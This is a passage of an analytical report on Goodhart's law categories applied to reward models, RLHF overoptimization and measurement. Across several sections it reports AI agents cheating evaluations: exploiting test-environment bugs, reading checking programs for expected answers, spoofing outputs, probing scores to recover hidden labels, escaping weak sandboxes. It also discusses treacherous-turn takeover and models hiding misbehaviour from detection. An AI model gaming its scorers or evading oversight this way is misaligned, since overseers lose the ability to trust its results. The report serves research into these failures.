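Researchers who study learned rewards usually call a dependence on non-causal features "causal confusion." In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between simulated robot movements. A known reward function supplied the preferences and served as the gold model. The robots had to reach a target, feed a person or scratch an itch.

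| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on test comparisons | Success after optimizing the learned reward | Success after optimizing the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The results resemble Garrabrant's test. The learned rewards were good at choosing between existing movements, but they failed once an algorithm generated new movements to score well on them. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The reward model had learned a slight correlation between fast movement and reward in the training data.

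The spinning arm also moved much faster than it usually did in the training data, so one could equally call the failure extremal. Tien and colleagues' next experiment is more informative because it changed which features the reward model could use. Removing the features that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint angles and velocities, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. Performance fell almost linearly with the number of these features they left in.

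Removing such features didn't help with feeding, where the reward model had learned the wrong relationship between reward and a feature that does matter, the distance between spoon and mouth. Most training movements approached the mouth from the front, and the model learned to reward a smaller signed distance instead of a smaller absolute one. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the mouth and then behind the person's head. The model was wrong about the shape of a real relationship outside the observed range, which is closer to Manheim and Garrabrant's "model insufficiency."

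Tien and colleagues have probably come closer than anyone else to separating the causal and extremal categories in a learned reward, though they did so without using or citing the taxonomy. Researchers still use the term "causal confusion". For example, *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) defines "reward confusion" as causal confusion that occurs during reward learning.

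### Taking length out of the reward model

For language models, most work on non-causal features concerns response length. *ODIN* (2024) used a reward model with two outputs, training one to correlate with length, the other to be uncorrelated with it, and their sum to predict human preferences. It then discarded the length output and trained the policy on the other.

The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Some of the bias remained. When people had preferred the shorter answer, the new model also scored it higher 45% of the time, up from 39% but still below chance. Eight college students compared answers of similar average length from the resulting policies and preferred the answers from policies trained with the new reward model. The main text cites Gao and colleagues but never mentions the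 taxonomy.

Removing a reward's correlation with length can discard real information about quality along with the bias, because informativeness may cause both length and quality. If it does, and length and quality have a correlation of 0.5, the best score that is uncorrelated with length has a correlation of only 0.87 with quality (√(1 − 0.5²)).

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from a definition closer to the original idea of intervention. Their ideal reward model would give an answer the same score if its length, and nothing else that matters, had been different. Testing this directly would require changing the length of answers without changing their content, which they consider very hard, so they instead penalize the reward model when its scores are distributed differently for short and long answers. Their causal diagram implies that an ideal model's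 scores would have the same distribution at every length. But if informativeness causes both length and quality, an ideal model would still score long answers higher on average. Wang and colleagues report that their method reduced several biases, including a tendency to agree with the user. They discuss earlier work on reward hacking without using Garrabrant's categories.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, do not have to name the unwanted features in advance. They split the model's internal representation of an answer into a causal part, which determines the reward, and a non-causal part. Training then strips the non-causal part of anything that helps predict preferences. They report less sensitivity to length and flattery, and better policies after PPO. But if people's choices in the data favour long answers,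 length does help predict preferences, and nothing in this training rule keeps it out of the causal part. A separate limit on how much information the causal part can hold may explain why the method works anyway. Their introduction cites Gao and colleagues on reward hacking but not the taxonomy.

A simulation avoids this uncertainty because its designer knows the causes. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates answers in which a hidden variable causes both the quality of the content and the length. The reward model receives the length and a noisy measure of the content. It learns to reward length, so each unit of padding raises the score by a fixed amount. A statistical correction brings this amount close to zero by first removing the part of the other variables that length can predict.

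Whether the correction helps depends on how one optimizes. This report's calculation assumes that quality and length each equal the hidden variable plus an independent error, that the content measure equals quality plus another independent error, and that the hidden variable and all three errors have a variance of 1. The best linear prediction of quality is then 0.6 times the content measure plus 0.2 times the length. Its correlation with quality is 0.84, against 0.82 for the content measure alone, so length is useful evidence as long as nobody manipulates it.

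The causal category therefore implies that removing length from the reward should help reinforcement learning, where a policy can learn to pad its answers, and slightly hurt best-of-n. *ODIN* tested its reward model with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and the simpler ReMax, but didn't report the matching best-of-n results.

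## Why has adversarial Goodhart not been turned into a measurement?

The adversarial category depends on what a second agent wants and can do. Experiments like the 2022 study record a proxy score and a gold reward, neither of which measures that agent's goals or abilities. Researchers in other fields have modelled gaming by specifying the agent's goals and abilities in advance, and such models can give exact predictions. It is much less clear how to specify them for a language model.

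### What the second agent wants

In Garrabrant's model, a second agent gains by tying its own goal W to the proxy U. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls this the main mechanism behind the original Goodhart's law and gives the everyday example of people who learn which metric an employer uses to choose between them.

Garrabrant's other main example is the "treacherous turn", a scenario in which a superintelligent AI behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. V is the AI doing what people want forever; U is the AI doing what people want during training, while it is too weak to take over; and W is whatever the AI wants to do with the universe. Good behaviour in training gets the AI to the point where it can pursue W, so it has a reason to maximise U.

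Each of the other categories has at least one workable remedy, such as a better-correlated proxy or a less extreme choice. Garrabrant writes of countering adversarial Goodhart that "we understand very little about how to do this". Keeping the proxy secret may work against people, but probably not against a superintelligence. The only other suggestion is to choose a very simple proxy and optimize it so hard that any plan with extra features scores worse. For example, someone who wants to go to Mars might search for the fastest way to get there, because a plan that also served an adversary's purposes would take longer. Garrabrant adds that this is not a good plan ("it is just all I have") and that the fastest trip would kill the passengers because of extremal Goodhart.

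### Campbell's law and cobra effects

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart by whether the regulator, who optimizes the proxy, also tries to influence the agent. If not, the result is adversarial misalignment, in which the agent selects or intervenes first, knowing what the regulator will select for later. If the regulator offers an incentive, the result is a cobra effect, and the agent's goal becomes its old goal plus the regulator's metric. In a normal cobra effect, the agent changes a cause of the metric that the regulator had treated as fixed, such as the number of cobras in captivity. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects, and its selection adds noise or pushes the metric into an extreme region.

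One form of adversarial misalignment has an equation. Manheim and Garrabrant name it after Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's observation that people corrupt the indicators others use to make decisions about them. In the notation of the 2017 post, the regulator selects for U = V + X, where X is an error, and the agent selects beforehand for the product W·X. A large product can mean that W and X are both very positive or both very negative, but the regulator then picks states with a high U, where X is usually positive, so there a large product means a large W.

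Manheim and Garrabrant don't work out any numbers, but their equation allows it. Suppose W averages zero and is independent of V and X. By this report's calculation, the correlation between W and W·X among the states the regulator keeps is

E[X] / √E[X²],

with both averages taken over those states. (Manheim and Garrabrant state that this correlation is zero before the regulator selects. That requires X to average zero, which their normal distribution doesn't guarantee.) If V and X are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the correlations are:

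| States the regulator keeps | Correlation between W and W·X |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| Top half | 0.56 |
| Top 10% | 0.85 |
| Top 1% | 0.93 |

The agent benefits more from its strange metric as the regulator optimizes harder. So the adversarial category can give numbers, as long as someone specifies the agent's goal and strategy.

The same example shows why a regulator would have trouble finding the numbers. Suppose W is also normal with variance 1, and the agent only removes every state in which W·X is negative. This removes half the states at every value of X, so V and X keep exactly the same distribution. A regulator who plots V against U therefore gets the same curve as if there were no agent. But if the regulator keeps the top 1% of states by U, the agent's filter raises the average W in those states from zero to 0.79 standard deviations.

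The steering does not harm the regulator here, because W and V are independent. Garrabrant's agent competes with the optimizer for resources, so V would normally fall. Even then, the curve depends only on the joint distribution of V and X in the remaining states. Errors could produce the same distribution without an adversary, so an adversary has no distinctive statistical effect. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge this when they write that agents create these effects "following any of the earlier paradigms".

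Manheim has repeatedly put off adversarial Goodhart. In his post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, he calls it "arguably more important" but leaves it for another paper and a later post. He later explained on LessWrong that multi-agent problems were hard and that he hadn't been clear enough about how they worked. The other paper, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, classifies failures that involve several agents. He summarizes them all as single-agent failures that arise from misaligned goals or poor coordination. They include tragedies of the commons, where each agent overuses a shared resource, and cases where one agent directly corrupts another. He thought the paper had been less successful than he had hoped "at cutting through the confusion."

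### The 2022 warning

Gao and colleagues instead say that adversarial Goodhart occurs "when the policy actively manipulates the proxy." Their definition makes the policy the adversary and doesn't include W. They didn't expect their experiments to capture the effect, because the models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies." They warned that the fitted laws may fail for more capable systems, perhaps through sudden shifts, or "phase changes."

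The warning is sensible advice about extrapolation, but it isn't a prediction. Gao and colleagues don't say how capable a policy has to be for the warning to apply, how they would recognize active manipulation, or how far the gold reward would depart from the curve. No result could count against the warning either. If the laws hold for a larger model, one can say that the model wasn't powerful enough, and if they fail, one can attribute the failure to adversarial Goodhart.

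Gao and colleagues had little data with which to estimate a capability threshold for adversarial Goodhart. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which they read as a sign of how far the policy exploits the reward model, was almost the same for the 1.2- and 6-billion-parameter policies. If exploitation grows with capability, the growth was too small to measure over a fivefold increase in size. Two sizes could easily miss a trend, so they list a more careful study of policy size as future work. They cite a study from the same year by Pan and colleagues that found phase transitions in some reinforcement learning environments, but they don't use it to estimate where one might occur for a language model.

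Garrabrant's definition of adversarial Goodhart even covers cases that would bend the gold reward curve in opposite directions. A policy that manipulates the reward model skilfully might reach high proxy scores with worthless answers, and the gold reward would fall sooner than the law predicts. In the treacherous turn, the policy gives answers that people actually want throughout training, because that serves W. The gold reward would then follow the proxy more closely than the law predicts and might never turn down. The category therefore stays at the first step of the five-step scale, where it is only a label.

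### Can one taxonomy mix statistics and motives?

Some readers noticed early on that the adversarial category was a different kind of thing from the others. Grue_Slinky, a pseudonymous user of the AI Alignment Forum, listed the taxonomy in October 2019 as a topic for a possible post and wrote it up as *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*. The post starts from three objections:

- "Adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category.
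- The taxonomy doesn't say what "Goodhart" means, and regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to be an example of it.
- Garrabrant defines the regressional and extremal categories (and perhaps the causal one) by statistics, but the adversarial one by agents.

Grue_Slinky had largely dropped the last objection by the time of writing. It is very hard to show that categories defined in different terms cover every case without overlapping. But no single formalism seems to capture Goodhart's law, so a mixed list may be "the best we can realistically do."

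Overlapping categories may be good enough for a list of things to watch out for, but they are a serious problem for measurement. Dividing a loss of gold reward into four parts requires categories that don't count the same loss twice, and a loss that an adversary causes by adding noise is both regressional and adversarial.

Grue_Slinky also softened the objection about breadth, and came to think that "adversarial" was a good category that needed dividing further. Grue_Slinky tried to divide it by asking how a designer can get the incentives wrong when delegating a task to an agent. The designer may reward the wrong final outcome, or reward the right one but set the wrong incentives along the way. In one example, a colleague was training an agent to move around a room. Penalties were common, rewards were hard to reach, and leaving the room ended the episode without a penalty, so the agent learned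 to leave at once. The agent may also corrupt the information that reaches the designer, as when executives at Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, inflated the earnings that determined their bonuses. Grue_Slinky wasn't sure whether that belongs in the same group as an AI that tampers with its own reward signal, and called the whole attempt half-baked.

The post doesn't retract the objection to the regressional category. If height and basketball ability are imperfectly correlated, picking players by height gives imperfect results, but height remains as good a guide as before, whereas Goodhart's law is supposed to be about a collapse. This is partly a dispute about a word. But if Grue_Slinky is right, the category with the clearest numerical predictions doesn't belong in the taxonomy. The category that Garrabrant considers closest to the original law has no numerical predictions.

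One of the post's examples does lead to a number. Suppose people pay 10% of their income in tax if they earn up to some limit, and 15% of their whole income if they earn more. With a limit of $50,000, someone who earns exactly that keeps $45,000. By this report's arithmetic, someone above the limit has to earn about $52,900 to keep as much. If people can choose how much they earn, and wouldn't do extra work to end up with less money, almost nobody should report an income between those two figures. This prediction about gaming follows from the tax rule and the taxpayers' aims, without statistics about past behaviour, and anyone could check it against tax records.

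### Fields that model gaming without the taxonomy

Computer scientists and economists have built formal models of gaming on this basis. In 2016, before Garrabrant's post, Moritz Hardt and colleagues described a game they called "strategic classification", in which an institution publishes a rule, for instance for granting loans, and applicants then spend money or effort changing their features to get a better decision. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues placed such games in a wider theory called performative prediction, which Wolf and colleagues later used to ask whether iterated RLHF converges. Charles Goodhart himself wrote a paper on the problem with Christopher Hennessy. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's description of that paper, a regulator tries to make a prediction, and an agent can manipulate the inputs to get a more favourable decision. The aim is to make machine learning models withstand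 the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's argument that relationships in past data change when a new policy gives people reasons to behave differently.

The following model is this report's own and much simpler than theirs, but it has the same ingredients. Each applicant has a quality V with variance σ², and the institution sees a score U that includes noise with variance τ². The institution estimates quality as b times the score plus a constant, and applicants want a high estimate. Raising the score by e takes an applicant e²/2g in effort, where g is their skill at gaming. An applicant therefore maximizes be − e²/2g, which gives e = bg, so everyone games the score more when the institution puts more weight on it.

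If skill at gaming has variance s² and is unrelated to quality, the variance of the score is now σ² + τ² + b²s². The weight that gives the best estimates is the covariance of quality and score divided by this variance, so a weight that is still right after people have responded to it must satisfy

b = σ² / (σ² + τ² + b²s²).

Without gaming, s is zero and the weight b is the fraction from the Gaussian identity. Gaming lowers b only when skill at gaming varies. With σ² = 1, no noise, and s² = 4, b falls from 1 to 0.5. Since b is also the squared correlation between score and quality, the score then explains only half of the variation in quality. If everyone were equally good at gaming, all scores would rise by the same amount and the ranking would stay the same.

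The equation also predicts that the correlation falls as the stakes rise. If the institution multiplies the reward for a high estimate by k, then s becomes ks, and for large k the squared correlation is roughly (σ/ks)^(2/3), so raising the stakes eightfold cuts it to about a quarter. The correlation approaches zero but stays positive, so at any fixed stakes, choosing the highest-scoring applicant is still better than choosing at random.

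Retraining always helps in the 2022 formula, but it can go wrong here. Suppose the institution refits b after each round of applications. If b is high, people game heavily, and the score is nearly worthless at the next fit. People then stop gaming, and the score looks trustworthy again. The slope of the updating rule shows that these swings die down only if the equilibrium weight is more than half of what it would be without gaming. With σ² = 1, no noise, and s² = 10, the equilibrium is 0.39, but repeated refitting ends up alternating between 0.89 and 0.11.

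On the five-step scale, this model reaches the top step for anyone who can measure the three variances and the stakes, so it is possible to operationalize gaming by an agent. Research on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a neural network) does something similar, and Gao and colleagues cite it as closely related to their work. The experimenter decides what the attacker wants and how much of the input the attacker may change, then counts how often the attack works.

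Majka and El-Mhamdi formalized Goodhart's law without an adversarial player and left concrete models of adversaries to future work.

The model above is hard to apply to RLHF because its inputs are hard to specify. A loan applicant wants the loan, and economists can estimate the cost of changing a credit score. A policy in training has no separate payoff that a researcher could look up, and it isn't obvious what it would lose by exploiting the reward model. A KL penalty discourages moving away from the initial policy, but the penalty is the same whether the move improves the policy's answers or exploits the reward model. RLHF also trains only one policy, while the model above has a population whose members differ in skill.

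### Models that exploit their scorers

The premise that models are "not powerful enough" is out of date, at least under the 2022 definition. In June, METR (2026), which tests the capabilities of AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR says a model cheats when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any public model it had tested with the same software.

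| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest informative tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

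One can still read the table as a rough comparison between a proxy, passing the test by any means, and a goal, solving the task in the intended way. The estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, so in this case exploitation of the scorer matters more than anything else about the result. But the comparison covers only one model after training, so it gives a single gap rather than a curve like those the scaling laws describe, and it can't show whether the gap opened gradually or suddenly during training. METR also suspects that the prompts and exact task wording affect how often a model cheats, which makes it harder to treat the rate as a property of the model.

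Garrabrant advised keeping proxies secret, though he expected secrecy to fail against a superintelligence. The results also suggest that it can fail much earlier. In some of the cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol uncovered information about the scoring that the tasks were meant to hide, and METR concluded that the model is not significantly beyond the state of the art.

Whether such a model is an adversary or only a strong optimizer depends on the definition. METR's definition of cheating, like that of Gao and colleagues, refers to what the model does, while Garrabrant's refers to what the agent wants. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for cobra effects, the agent's goal after the regulator offers an incentive is its old goal plus the metric. The agent has a separate goal W only if its goal includes something besides the metric. If its old goal is zero, it wants exactly what the regulator is measuring,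 and calling it an adversary adds nothing to saying that it optimizes the metric very well.

The available evidence on motives mostly suggests that agents aim for the metric. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July, the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Agents would behave this way whether they mainly wanted a high score or wanted it as a means to some other goal, W. To tell which, researchers would need a situation in which W and the score conflict, and they would need to know what W is, for instance by planting it.

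A fall in detected cheating would also be ambiguous, since it could mean that adversarial Goodhart is becoming either less or more of a problem. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because more worrying tendencies would then probably show up too. But it also observed that the model reasoned a good deal about its test environment, and it would be more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

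## How have later papers used the categories?

After the 2022 study, researchers could have built experiments around the four categories, used them to analyse results, or only cited them. This section covers eight papers from 2023 to 2026 that cite the taxonomy or study overoptimization. They were found while planning this report, not through a systematic search, so they show some ways of using the taxonomy but not how common each one is.

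None of the eight papers uses a category to design an experiment or a proof. One uses the categories to label exploits that other people had already collected. Five mention the taxonomy only as related work, and the remaining two measure overoptimization without using the taxonomy.

### Why true reward falls after a policy hits a wall

Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall of true reward without using the taxonomy. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward for each action. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The policy's total reward is the sum of each of these frequencies times the corresponding reward.

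This makes each policy a point in a space. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, because the frequencies can't be negative and have to fit the way the environment works. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. The true reward and the proxy are separated by some angle.

Optimization starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a wall and can only continue along it. The true reward can start to fall there only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the wall's perpendicular.

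In a two-dimensional example calculated for this report, the proxy and true rewards point 45° apart. The wall's perpendicular is 30° from the proxy, on the same side as the true reward. Before the wall, each unit of movement adds 1 to the proxy and 0.71 to the true reward. Along the wall, each unit adds 0.5 to the proxy but subtracts 0.26 from the true reward. If the perpendicular were 60° from the proxy instead, the true reward would still rise by 0.26 per unit along the wall.

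A real problem has many walls that can change the path's direction, and Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases from one stretch of the path to the next. Later stretches run closer to a right angle with the proxy, so true reward is more likely to fall.

To find out how often it happens, they generated grids, trees and random decision problems. In each, they drew a true reward and an unrelated second reward at random, then made ten proxies by mixing the two in different proportions. To measure the damage, they rescaled each reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then recorded the "normalised drop height", which is how far the true reward falls from its peak to its value under full optimization. A true reward that peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.6 has a drop of 0.2. The share of experiments with a drop, 19.3%, depends on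 this mix of environments and proxies, so it isn't an estimate for real tasks.

The geometry also gives a stopping rule for a developer who knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. The developer should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times what it was before the first wall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that below this threshold, the next step would lower at least one true reward within that angle, and above it, none.

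In the two-dimensional example, the threshold is 0.71. The rule correctly stops at the 30° wall, where the proxy gains 0.5 per unit, and correctly continues along the 60° wall, where it gains 0.87. But the rule would also stop at the 30° wall if the true reward leaned away from the wall, and in that case continuing would have added 0.97 per unit to the true reward. The rule often stops too soon because it is designed to be safe for every true reward within the angle.

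In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smallest in the random decision problems, where the median was about 0.1%, and largest in grids with a cliff that the agent could slip off. The rule also requires a reliable estimate of θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest basing it on the method and data used to learn the reward, or on expert judgments, and warn that the guarantee fails if the true angle is larger than the estimate. Applying the rule to a language model would be much harder, since every possible beginning of an answer is a separate state.

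This argument doesn't use any of the four categories, although two would fit it. Mixing the true reward with an unrelated one gives Garrabrant's U = V + X, apart from the scale, and the walls resemble the boundary in his example of a bell curve inside a ball. One could therefore call the result extremal Goodhart with a regressional proxy, but that label isn't enough to predict whether the true reward will fall at a particular wall, which depends on the angles.

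### Ensembles, and training without a reward model

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the 2022 experiment with open models and tested ensembles as a remedy. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons, with different random seeds, and optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against all five. A 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. In some runs they deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons, because human annotators often disagree at least that much.

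They combined the five scores in three ways:

- taking the average;
- taking the lowest score;
- taking the average and subtracting a penalty for the variance among the five.

The experiments ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold reward over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. There was no overoptimization in this range when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the lowest or by penalizing their variance. Simply averaging the scores still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

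Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Using the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced it, but to prevent it the researchers also had to add a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, they needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially lowered the gold reward.

Researchers could have used the regressional category to predict part of this. If each reward model's error has one part that all five share and another part of its own, averaging the five models cuts the variance of the second part to a fifth and leaves the shared part unchanged. By this report's calculation, if a single model's error has the same variance as the gold reward, averaging raises the gold reward of the best-of-n winner by 29% when the models share none of their error, and by 12% when they share half of the error variance. Before optimizing anything, a researcher could estimate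 the size of the unshared part from the disagreement among the five models. Coste and colleagues got the idea of an ensemble from earlier machine learning research on combining estimators, and their experiments don't use the category.

The results also don't settle Gao's guess on the forum that a naive ensemble would do a lot worse than one large reward model, because the main comparison is between an ensemble and its individual members. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, since all the members can make similar mistakes.

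In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) looked for the same curve in algorithms that have no separate reward model. These algorithms, of which Direct Preference Optimization is the best known, train the policy directly on the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues used three of them to train models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as KL increased, and the decline often began during the first pass through the data. They also fitted the 2022 reinforcement learning law to these results, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward.

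The taxonomy is hard to apply to this case because all four categories start from a proxy that someone optimizes, but here the only score is one that researchers can calculate from the policy's own probabilities. The 2022 equation is easier to apply because it requires only a distance and a measure of quality. Later measurements have covered other conditions, such as Wolf and colleagues' four rounds of retraining.

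### Labels for known exploits

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) applies the categories to Terminal-Wrench, a collection of recorded runs in which AI agents either solve command-line tasks or cheat the programs that check their work. Terminal-Wrench's creators had already sorted the cheating into 11 types. Belenky and colleagues write that these types map onto the Goodhart categories, and they give labels for four.

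| Exploit type | What the agent does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | Passes the check without doing the real work | Extremal |
| Output spoofing | Fakes the output that the check looks for | Extremal |
| Constraint loophole | Follows the letter of the task but not its intent | Causal |
| Structural extraction | Reads the checking program to find the expected answers | Adversarial |

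The paper labels none of the four types in the table as regressional. It defines adversarial Goodhart as an optimizer actively exploiting the gap between the proxy and the true objective, which describes all four. The agents that cheated had received a prompt telling them to, so none found an exploit by accident. Someone could reasonably relabel a constraint loophole from "causal" to "adversarial" without changing any of the paper's results.

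Belenky and colleagues argue that the categories matter because each needs a different remedy. As future work, they propose labeling every run with its Goodhart category and with the defect in the checking program that allowed the exploit. The defect label would probably be more useful to someone repairing the program, because it identifies what to fix.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) offers common terms for describing systems of AI agents that do research. It mentions the four Goodhart categories in one sentence of an appendix on related work. The main text sorts known exploits by which protection failed. For example, some agents worked out hidden answers by submitting both possible labels for an example and comparing the scores, using a channel the designers should have closed. Other agents ran the tests directly and read off the answers because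 the sandbox had failed to isolate them.

Akhbari could have used the regressional category to calculate the size of the effect in another example, in which an agent runs the same method with many random seeds and reports only the best result. If the results differ only by normally distributed noise, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the method's true average. This is the same m as in best-of-n sampling. Akhbari calls the corresponding effect in a search over many candidates an "overfitting tax" and describes how it grows, but gives no formula.

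### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart

A rival classification sorts cases by what happens to the goal as optimization continues without limit. The "weak" and "strong" labels that El-Mhamdi and Hoang introduced in 2024 depend on the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options. A year later, Majka and El-Mhamdi based their definitions mainly on the average value of the goal:

- **No Goodhart:** the measure stays correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its highest possible value.
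- **Benign:** the correlation vanishes, but the goal still approaches its highest value.
- **Weak:** the goal stays below some level short of its highest value.
- **Strong:** the goal sinks to its lowest possible value.

The same case can therefore have two different labels. El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the 2024 labels below, and the 2025 labels follow from the later definitions.

| Goal and error | What happens to the goal | 2024 label | 2025 label |
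|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal, independent | Keeps rising | Weak | Benign |
| Bounded goal, independent exponential error | Rises to a plateau | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded goal, independent power-law error | Rises, then falls back to its initial average | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential goal, heavy-tailed error that is largest where the goal is low | Falls to its lowest value | Not treated | Strong |

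The predictions come from theorems that derive each outcome from a condition on the goal and the error, such as how heavy their tails are and whether they depend on each other. The category names alone aren't predictions, since "strong" only describes an outcome. In principle, a researcher can check the condition before optimizing, then see whether the predicted outcome occurs. For example, if the goal and the error are independent and both normally distributed, a drop in the goal's value during optimization would contradict the theorem.

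The extremal category has no such condition. Often the only evidence that an optimizer has reached an extreme region is that the proxy has stopped tracking the goal. Researchers can therefore use the category to explain any fall after it happens, but it doesn't help them rule out a fall in advance.

The newer division also has problems. Its definitions describe a limit, but every experiment stops somewhere. A gold reward that is falling at 10 nats could later level off, which would be weak Goodhart, or sink to its minimum, which would be strong Goodhart. A language model with a maximum answer length has a finite number of possible answers, so the limit of best-of-n sampling is the gold reward of whichever answer has the highest proxy score.

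The condition may also be impossible to check when the goal is what people actually want. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the newer division to argue for limits on AI training, and cite the older taxonomy only among related work. They argue that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its stated objective, because models, data and computing time are limited, and that the stated objective never fully captures the developers' intent. In their view, optimization stays safe only if the combined error from these two sources has a thinner tail than the goal. They consider this unlikely for general-purpose AI, where the error can grow in any respect that the objective leaves open, and conclude that strong Goodhart is a plausible default.

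But they write that nobody can determine in advance which regime applies, because the true goal can't be expressed mathematically. So the division can yield testable predictions when a gold model stands in for the goal but, on their view, not when the goal is human intent. Even a gold model might not help much in their setting, because they apply the theorems to a distribution of trained models instead of answers. Each data point would require a whole training run, and observing the tail would require a great many runs.

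This uncertainty also weakens their case for treating strong Goodhart as the default. If nobody can measure the error's tail, the claim that it is heavy rests only on the many ways errors could grow. Knowing the tail wouldn't be enough, because the outcome also depends on how the errors relate to the goal.

Maier and colleagues recommend stopping optimization early enough to leave a safety margin, or limiting the model's capacity, but they don't give a way to calculate either limit. Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for calculating when to stop. To use it, a developer needs to know how far apart the proxy and the true reward could be, but not where the true reward will start to fall. The developer loses some reward by stopping early in many cases where the true reward would not have fallen.

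## What would a predictive use of the taxonomy have required?

People can't test a claim about extremal Goodhart until they agree on which failures are extremal, and there is little sign that they do. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy*, a LessWrong post, applies the four categories to conversations in which people treat agreement as a sign of good reasoning. Power over someone is one way to get more agreement. In a comment, the post's author describes classifying this as adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again, and invites readers to argue for extremal. People who deceive the powerful are clearly adversaries, but someone who notices that acting with higher status wins arguments may only have found a noise variable.

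Commenters in the same thread also disagreed about the regressional and extremal categories. The author thought they differed only in degree. Another reader thought they were mutually exclusive, arguing that a regressional proxy fails as soon as one optimizes it, while an extremal proxy works well up to very high values. That reader's example of a regressional failure was emptying an inbox by automatically deleting all incoming email, which is causal Goodhart by Garrabrant's definitions.

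If people can't apply the categories consistently, no result can count against the taxonomy. Suppose someone predicts that retraining fixes extremal failures and no others. If a failure labeled extremal persists after retraining, a defender can relabel it causal.

Labeling mistakes also weaken a test. By this report's calculation, if four categories are equally common and each rater picks the right one 70% of the time, two raters agree on about 52% of cases. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, would be 0.36, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A remedy that helps only one category would then appear to have 60% of its true advantage there, and detecting that advantage would take almost three times as many cases as with perfect labeling.

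No published figure seems to exist for how well raters agree on the four Goodhart categories. The closest evidence comes from language models that judge whether AI agents have cheated. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), four such judges scored the same 2,272 runs. They agreed more on how suspicious runs were relative to one another than on which category each run belonged to, though differences in the judges' information about the tasks may have added to the disagreement. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and had two judges classify only whether an agent had hacked its reward. Both judges flagged 681 runs.

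Fewer categories wouldn't necessarily help. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) has two categories, flawed rewards and badly constrained environments, and calls the boundary between them "necessarily fuzzy." *goodhart typology via structure function and randomness* proposes three, based on which aspect of the causal diagram an agent gets wrong. A rater must know the true diagram to apply these three, and that is rarely possible for a failure found in practice.

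An experimenter who plants the flaw knows what it is, and the category depends on what they changed, so nobody has to classify the result. The 2022 design, with its gold model, makes such experiments possible for all four categories.

### Noise, and a missing range

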